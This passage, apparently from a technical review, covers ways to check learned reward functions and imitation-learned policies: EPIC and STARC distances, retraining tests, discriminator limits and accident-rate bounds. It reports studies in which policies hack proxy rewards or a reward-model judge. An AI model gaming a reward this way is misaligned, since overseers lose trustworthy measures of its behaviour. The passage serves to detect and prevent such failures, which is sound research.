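| PARED | Eight numbers | Few features, refitted weights |
| RARO | Two full answers to one question | Reasoning before the verdict, and ties |
| R-AIRL | The reasoning and the answer | Both writers among the good and the bad examples |

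RARO's protection is the least direct, since nothing prevents the critic from identifying a poet's work by its line breaks. In mathematics, the critic receives only short final answers, which leave little room for style.

The evidence is clearest for R-AIRL's labels, but they require questions with one short correct answer. Comparing a response with that answer is almost what a verifier does, and training directly on a verifier's reward gave higher accuracy than R-AIRL in all nine cases. Stories and advice have no such answer, so the designer has to choose features, and the policy learns to resemble the expert only in those features. PARED's eight numbers, for instance, don't directly measure whether a response is true, so a false response with the right length, topics and scores gets the same reward as a true one.

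## How to check a learned reward and a claim of closeness to the expert

A team that trains a policy from demonstrations may make three claims: that the learned reward is the expert's, that the policy stays near the expert's states, and that staying near them is safe. The team has to test the first claim in situations that the demonstrations leave out, because many rewards explain the demonstrations equally well. To test the second, it has to compare new runs of the policy with demonstrations that weren't used in training. To test the third, it has to estimate how often the expert's behaviour ends in harm.

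### Distances between rewards that ignore shaping

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, compare two rewards without training a policy on either. Their distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), first removes any potential shaping from each reward:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

Here S, S′ and A are two states and an action that the tester draws at random and independently. If ρ is the correlation between the two cleaned rewards over a chosen test distribution of transitions, then

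distance = √( (1 − ρ) / 2 )

The EPIC distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. It is 0 between the relaxed driver's reward and its shaped version, even though their correlation over the expert's states was only 0.28.

The relaxed and anxious rewards also have a distance of 0, because the anxious reward is 101 times the relaxed one, minus 100. Ignoring scale makes sense when a policy will optimise the reward alone. But the two drivers disagreed about a shortcut with a bonus of 10, so a distance of 0 doesn't show that it's safe to add the learned reward to another one.

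Gleave and colleagues prove that the best policy for the learned reward loses at most 16K‖R‖/(1 − γ) times the distance in true return. Here ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward, and K is the largest ratio, over all transitions and time steps, of the probability that either reward's best policy visits a transition to that transition's probability under the test distribution. The limit is loose. In the road-and-ditch example, with a test distribution that covers all states and actions equally, it is informative only for distances below about 0.02.

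The choice of test distribution can determine the result. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage for a maze in which the learner has to go around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage equals the true reward except near one spot on the wrong side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. For Mirage and three learned rewards, the table gives the distance from the true reward and the true return of policies trained on each.

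| Reward | Distance on the expert's runs | Distance on expert and random runs | Return, policy trained alongside | Return, fresh policy | Return, fresh policy, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00005 | 0.00004 | – | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.10 | 0.06 | – | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.52 | 0.40 | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.93 | 0.89 | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
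| Mirage | 0.00005 | 0.40 | – | −30.4 | −29.1 |

On the expert's runs, the distance between Mirage and the true reward is zero, apart from sampling error. Adding random runs shows that the two rewards differ. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a trained expert's states as the test distribution for its humanoid experiments, and this kind of choice hides a reward like Mirage.

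### Transitions that never happen

The EPIC formula pairs states at random, so it needs the reward for impossible transitions, such as driving from the ditch back to the road. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that learned rewards are inaccurate on these transitions because the training data doesn't include them. Suppose a program learns the shaped reward perfectly, except that it gives 0 instead of −50 for leaving the ditch. If the test covers all states and actions equally, the learned reward's EPIC distance from the relaxed driver's reward rises from 0 to 0.80, although no policy's return has changed.

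*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) compares two rewards using only transitions that can occur. One version takes any policy, such as one that acts at random, and calculates its value function V under each reward. For each reward, it then replaces the value for every state and action with the average of R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′) over the possible next states, and divides the result by its overall size. The distance is the difference between the two results, and it is 0 exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the environment in the same order.

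Suppose policy B's return is at least as high as policy A's under the learned reward. Switching from A to B then lowers the true return by at most a constant times the STARC distance between the learned and true rewards, times the gap between the best and worst possible true returns. A matching lower bound guarantees that, if the distance is large, some switch of this kind lowers the true return substantially. EPIC has no such guarantee. Its bound grows with the size of the reward values, which shaping can inflate without changing how policies compare.

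STARC distances depend on the environment. The reward that assigned 50.5 to every swerve is at distance 0 from the relaxed driver's reward on the old road, but not after the road gets a guard rail. So a tester should compute the distance using the transitions of the environment where the policy will run.

In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the STARC distance correlated at 0.86 with the true return lost, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. The size of the estimated distance is less reliable. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped version of it, when the distance should have been 0. A random reward scored 1.38 and the reversed reward 1.71, so the ranking was still right. They think the estimate was too high because the calculation sums absolute values, so random errors cannot cancel.

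All these distances need a true reward to compare with, which usually exists only in benchmarks. When there is no true reward, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods or from different data, because rewards are more likely to be right if many of them agree. Such agreement is weak evidence if every method learned from the same narrow set of recordings.

### Training a fresh policy

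Diwan and colleagues used a more direct test, training a new policy from scratch on the frozen reward. In the maze, the policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards did about as well as policies trained on the true reward, but fresh policies trained on AIRL's final rewards failed. Fu, Luo and Levine had reported a good result with a moved wall, but in Diwan and colleagues' test, fresh policies trained on AIRL's state-only reward scored −22.7 after the wall moved, compared with −6.6 for the true reward.

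McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied the causes of such failures in rewards learned from comparisons between pieces of behaviour. On Half-Cheetah, they varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total. More training improved the original policy but made fresh policies worse. The likely reason is that a skilled policy produces mostly good behaviour to compare, so the reward model learns little about the clumsy behaviour a fresh policy starts with.

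Another experiment used two rooms joined by a doorway, with a reward for staying in the inner room. The original policy rarely left that room, so the learned reward outside it was mostly guesswork and sometimes higher than anywhere inside. Some fresh policies then earned almost nothing. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five separately trained reward models, every fresh policy did at least as well as the original one. Averaging hardly affected the original policies, so evaluating only those would have missed the difference.

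The result of a test can also depend on how long the policy trains. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) trained fresh policies on corrected proxy rewards in the traffic, insulin and pandemic simulators and found nearly optimal performance in all three. But performance in the insulin task got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the correction. The paper recommends using the same number of training steps both times. This is sensible for deployment, but a test should also train for longer, to check whether good performance depends on stopping early.

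Retraining can also give the wrong answer, because a good reward fails the test if the training algorithm can't optimise it, and a bad reward passes if its mistakes don't matter in the test environment. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks A first, C second and B last. Both lead to A while it is available, but without A the learned reward leads to C, the user's least preferred option.

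### Looking at what the reward responds to

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) used saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, to guess the rule a reward network had learned. They then tested the guess on images they had edited by hand. They trained the networks on the true reward values, which should be easier than inferring a reward from demonstrations.

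In a small gridworld, the true reward was 1 when the agent reached and covered a goal square. The network had apparently learned to output 1 whenever no goal was visible. Its output was close to 1 when the researchers deleted the goal from the image, and close to 0 when they added a second goal, even though the agent had reached the first. In the Atari game Seaquest, the network responded mainly to the score display.

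A wrong rule doesn't always produce a bad policy. Policies trained on the gridworld network did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward, even in a version with two goals. They would presumably fail if the gridworld contained an object that removed all the goals, because the network would reward touching it. Michaud and colleagues conclude that these methods can show what a reward depends on, but not how a policy trained on it will behave.

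### A driving test for rewards

A tester may only need to know whether the learned reward leads to acceptable behaviour. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, call a robot aligned if every policy that is optimal under its reward is also optimal under the human's. They assume that the robot acts optimally for its reward, and that both rewards are weighted sums of the same known features. Let Φ(s, a) be the expected feature totals if the robot takes action a in state s and then follows the human's best policy. The robot is aligned if its weights w′ satisfy

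w′ · ( Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b) ) > 0

for every state s, every best action a and every worse action b. The strict inequality excludes the reward that is zero everywhere. In the road-and-ditch example, the condition reduces to preferring the road to the ditch, so one question is enough. Both the relaxed and the anxious driver pass, and a tester who cares about the shortcut has to add a question about it.

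In a gridworld with a goal, ordinary land and water, a tester could verify any such robot with two questions: whether it would rather reach the goal than keep walking, and whether it would rather cross land than water. A tester who can only observe the robot's actions cannot verify it exactly, because the robot may act differently the next time it reaches the same state.

Brown and colleagues also built tests from people's preferences instead of a known reward. In a driving simulator, when a program with a known reward supplied the preferences, the best tests classified every candidate reward correctly, one of them with only six questions. In a pilot study with human answers, accuracy was 72%. The method assumes that the robot's answers follow from the reward it acts on. With a learned reward, the team can avoid this assumption by reading the reward's weights directly, but it still has to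 find out what the human wants.

### Reconstructing a language model's reward

Some researchers treat a trained language model as the expert and try to recover the reward behind its training. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (*Insights from the Inverse*, 2024) trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text. For each model, they inferred a reward that scored the trained version's text above the original's. The inferred rewards classified text as toxic or not with 84% and 89% accuracy.

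This was slightly better than the reward used in training, so the accuracy measures how well the inferred reward detects toxicity rather than how closely it copies the original. The researchers saved 60 versions of the reward for the smaller model. Eight classified text about equally well but scored it quite differently. Some mainly penalised toxic text, and others mainly rewarded harmless text.

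Joselowitz and colleagues also trained the original models on the inferred rewards. For the smaller model, the probability of toxic output fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% using the true reward. For the larger model, it fell from 23.7% to 22.3%, compared with 22.2% using the true reward. The result for the larger model is a weak test, because even the true reward barely reduced its toxicity.

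In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) infer a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. They process the data in five rounds, each starting from the previous round's distribution, and treat a narrowing distribution as evidence that the reward is becoming less ambiguous. They then train a model on the distribution's average reward. Training on the average from the first round led to reward hacking, with repetitive text that drifted off topic and ended abruptly. Training on averages from later rounds avoided this and reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward. On a helpfulness task, the trained model's response scored higher under the inferred reward than the original model's in about 73% of pairs.

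The shrinking distribution is weaker evidence than the retraining result, because the method represents the uncertainty of each weight separately. The commuters' choices, for example, determined only the difference between the weights on minutes and turns. Suppose each weight starts with a standard deviation of 1, and the data fix the difference to within 0.01. Each weight's standard deviation is still about 0.7, but this kind of approximation gives about 0.01.

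Bou and colleagues also found that the uncertainty of a text's reward correlated at 0.99 with how unusual the text was. Much of this correlation follows from the formula, because the variance of a weighted sum grows with the size of its features. Researchers can therefore use the uncertainty to flag unusual text, but not to detect a reward that is wrong about ordinary text. In both studies, the researchers could check their results because they had chosen the original reward themselves.

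### What a discriminator can show

The second claim, that the policy stays near the expert's states, often rests on a discriminator that cannot tell the two apart. If a classifier sees equal numbers of states from the expert and the learner, the best possible accuracy is

½ + ½ × total variation distance

The two drivers' state distributions are 0.74 apart, so the best possible classifier can tell them apart with 87% accuracy. Because the distance limits how accurate any classifier can be, an accuracy of 60% on new data shows that the distance is at least 0.2, apart from sampling error. An accuracy of 50% only shows that the distance is at least 0, so a discriminator can prove that two distributions differ, but not that they are close.

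Suppose the expert always drives at 50 km/h, and the learner drives at 20 half the time and at 80 the other half. Their speeds never overlap, but the averages are equal, so a logistic regression on speed gives every state a probability of ½ of coming from the expert. Adding the square of the speed as an input would let the regression tell them apart. Wiliński and colleagues make the same point about PARED, where the type of discriminator determines which differences the reward can detect.

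A finite set of demonstrations can make a learner seem further from the expert than it is, or closer. A powerful discriminator can memorise the demonstrations and distinguish them from perfect imitations, as happened with the robot arm. A learner that replays recorded runs at random will match those recordings exactly, even if they cover only a small part of what the expert does. Both problems are reasons to test on demonstrations that were not used to train the policy or the discriminator.

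The number of independent runs matters more than the number of steps. Ten runs of 1,000 steps contain 10,000 states, but perhaps only ten different traffic situations. In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 1/n rate, n is likewise the number of whole demonstrations.

### Choosing settings without the true reward

Every method in this field has settings to choose, such as a penalty weight or when to stop training. In tests of ORPO and DRIL, researchers chose these settings using the true reward, but a team that needs a learned reward doesn't have the true one.

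The team can't settle on a penalty weight using only the quantities it can measure. Picking the weight with the highest proxy return will tend to give one near zero, and picking the weight that keeps the policy closest to the base policy will give the heaviest. Error on held-out demonstrations isn't a reliable guide either, because it can fall while the policy gets worse, as in Simchowitz and colleagues' simulations.

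A better judge, such as a person or a stronger model, can help check a learned reward. In an experiment with a language model, Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. When they trained on the proxy without a penalty, the true score fell from 16.4 to 9.2. It rose to 16.8 with a KL penalty and 16.9 with a chi-squared penalty. They did not train on the large model's score because they found that enough optimisation could hack it too.

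Choosing among finished policies exploits the judge's errors less than training does, but it still favours policies that scored too high by luck. If 20 policies are equally good and the judge's errors are random, the highest score will on average be 1.9 standard deviations too high. Scoring the chosen policy again on new runs corrects this.

### One thousand demonstrations without an accident

Suppose a team has 1,000 independent demonstrations, none of which contains an accident. If the expert has an accident with probability p per run, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This is about 5% when p is 0.3%, so the team can say with 95% confidence only that the expert's accident rate is below about 0.3%. In general, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of accident-free demonstrations, so showing a rate below one in a million takes about 3 million demonstrations without an accident.

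Suppose the total variation distance between the learner's runs and the expert's is 0.01. The probability of any event can then differ by up to one percentage point, so the learner's accident rate could be as high as 1.3%. A policy this close to an expert with no recorded accidents could therefore have 1,300 accidents in 100,000 trips.

The distance in this calculation has to compare whole runs. With γ = 0.99, the first step of each run makes up 1% of discounted time, so a policy could collide for one step at the start of every run and still have an occupancy measure within 0.01 of the expert's.

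A limit on the chi-squared divergence gives better protection against rare events. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the learner's accident rate is at most

p + √( χ² p (1 − p) )

With χ² = 0.01 and p = 0.3%, this limit is 0.85%. If p is one in a million, it falls to about one in 10,000, while the total variation limit is still above 1%. But the team has to know that the divergence is this small, and a thousand demonstrations provide almost no information about states that the expert visits once in a million runs.

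The demonstrations must also be independent and come from the conditions in which the policy will run. A thousand summer trips by ten drivers provide little evidence about driving on ice. Even states that the expert visits may be dangerous for a less skilled driver, for example on a narrow mountain road that the expert handles easily.

If the team can test the learner itself, 1,000 accident-free runs put an upper bound of 0.3% on its accident rate without relying on any claim about the expert. Closeness to the expert is most useful when such tests are too dangerous or when nobody can list all possible accidents in advance.

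### Estimating the correlation between proxy and true reward

ORPO's guarantee requires a penalty weight of at least σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the proxy's standard deviation and r is the proxy's correlation with the true reward. The team can calculate σ from the base policy's runs, but r is unknown.

The team could estimate r with a partial audit. It would sample states and actions from the base policy's runs, ask people to score them, and correlate the scores with the proxy. If 100 scores give a correlation of 0.6, the usual 95% confidence interval is 0.46 to 0.71, which puts the penalty weight between 0.70σ and 0.89σ. The team should use the larger weight, because the guarantee no longer holds if r is overestimated, while underestimating r only makes the policy more cautious. Random errors in the scores also make the policy more cautious, because they lower the measured correlation.

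If the proxy is a model trained on scores, its error on held-out scores gives a lower bound on r, its correlation with the true reward. For example, if the mean squared error is 19% of the variance of the true reward, r is at least √(1 − 0.19) = 0.9.

Rare events can make such an audit badly wrong. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward except in one state in 10,000, where an accident lowers the true reward by 1,000 standard deviations of the ordinary reward. That state accounts for most of the variance of the true reward, so the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward is only about 0.1. An audit of 100 random states has a 99% chance of missing the accident state. The measured correlation would then be 1, which would imply that no penalty is necessary.

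The team can also sample states that the learner visits much more often than the base policy, where errors in the proxy do the most damage. If people can score these states reliably, the team can estimate the learner's true return directly by having them score a random sample of its steps. The team then needs the correlation only to set the penalty before training. Neither method works well if people cannot tell how good a single step is until much later.

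### Checks and what they rule out

The right checks depend on whether the team intends to keep the learned reward or only the policy. McKinney and colleagues note that someone who needs only a passable policy for the training environment can discard the learned reward. In that case, retraining matters much less and testing the policy matters more.

| Check | What a pass rules out | What stays open |
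|---|---|---|
| Train several fresh policies on the frozen reward, for longer than before and in changed environments | A reward that works only for the policy trained alongside it | Errors that no test environment reveals |
| On a benchmark, measure the distance to the true reward over expert and random runs | A method that fails even on a task with a known answer | Whether the reward for the real task is right |
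| Edit inputs by hand, for example by removing the goal | Reliance on the cues tested | Other false cues |
| Compare the reward's ranking of chosen runs with people's | Wrong answers to those trade-offs | Trade-offs nobody asked about |
| Train several discriminators with different inputs and test them on new runs | Large differences that these discriminators can detect | Differences in missing inputs and rare states |
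| Score a random sample of the base policy's steps | A weak correlation in ordinary states | Rare states where the proxy is badly wrong |
| Count accidents in n independent runs of the policy | With 95% confidence, a rate above about 3/n if there are none | Rarer accidents and changed conditions |
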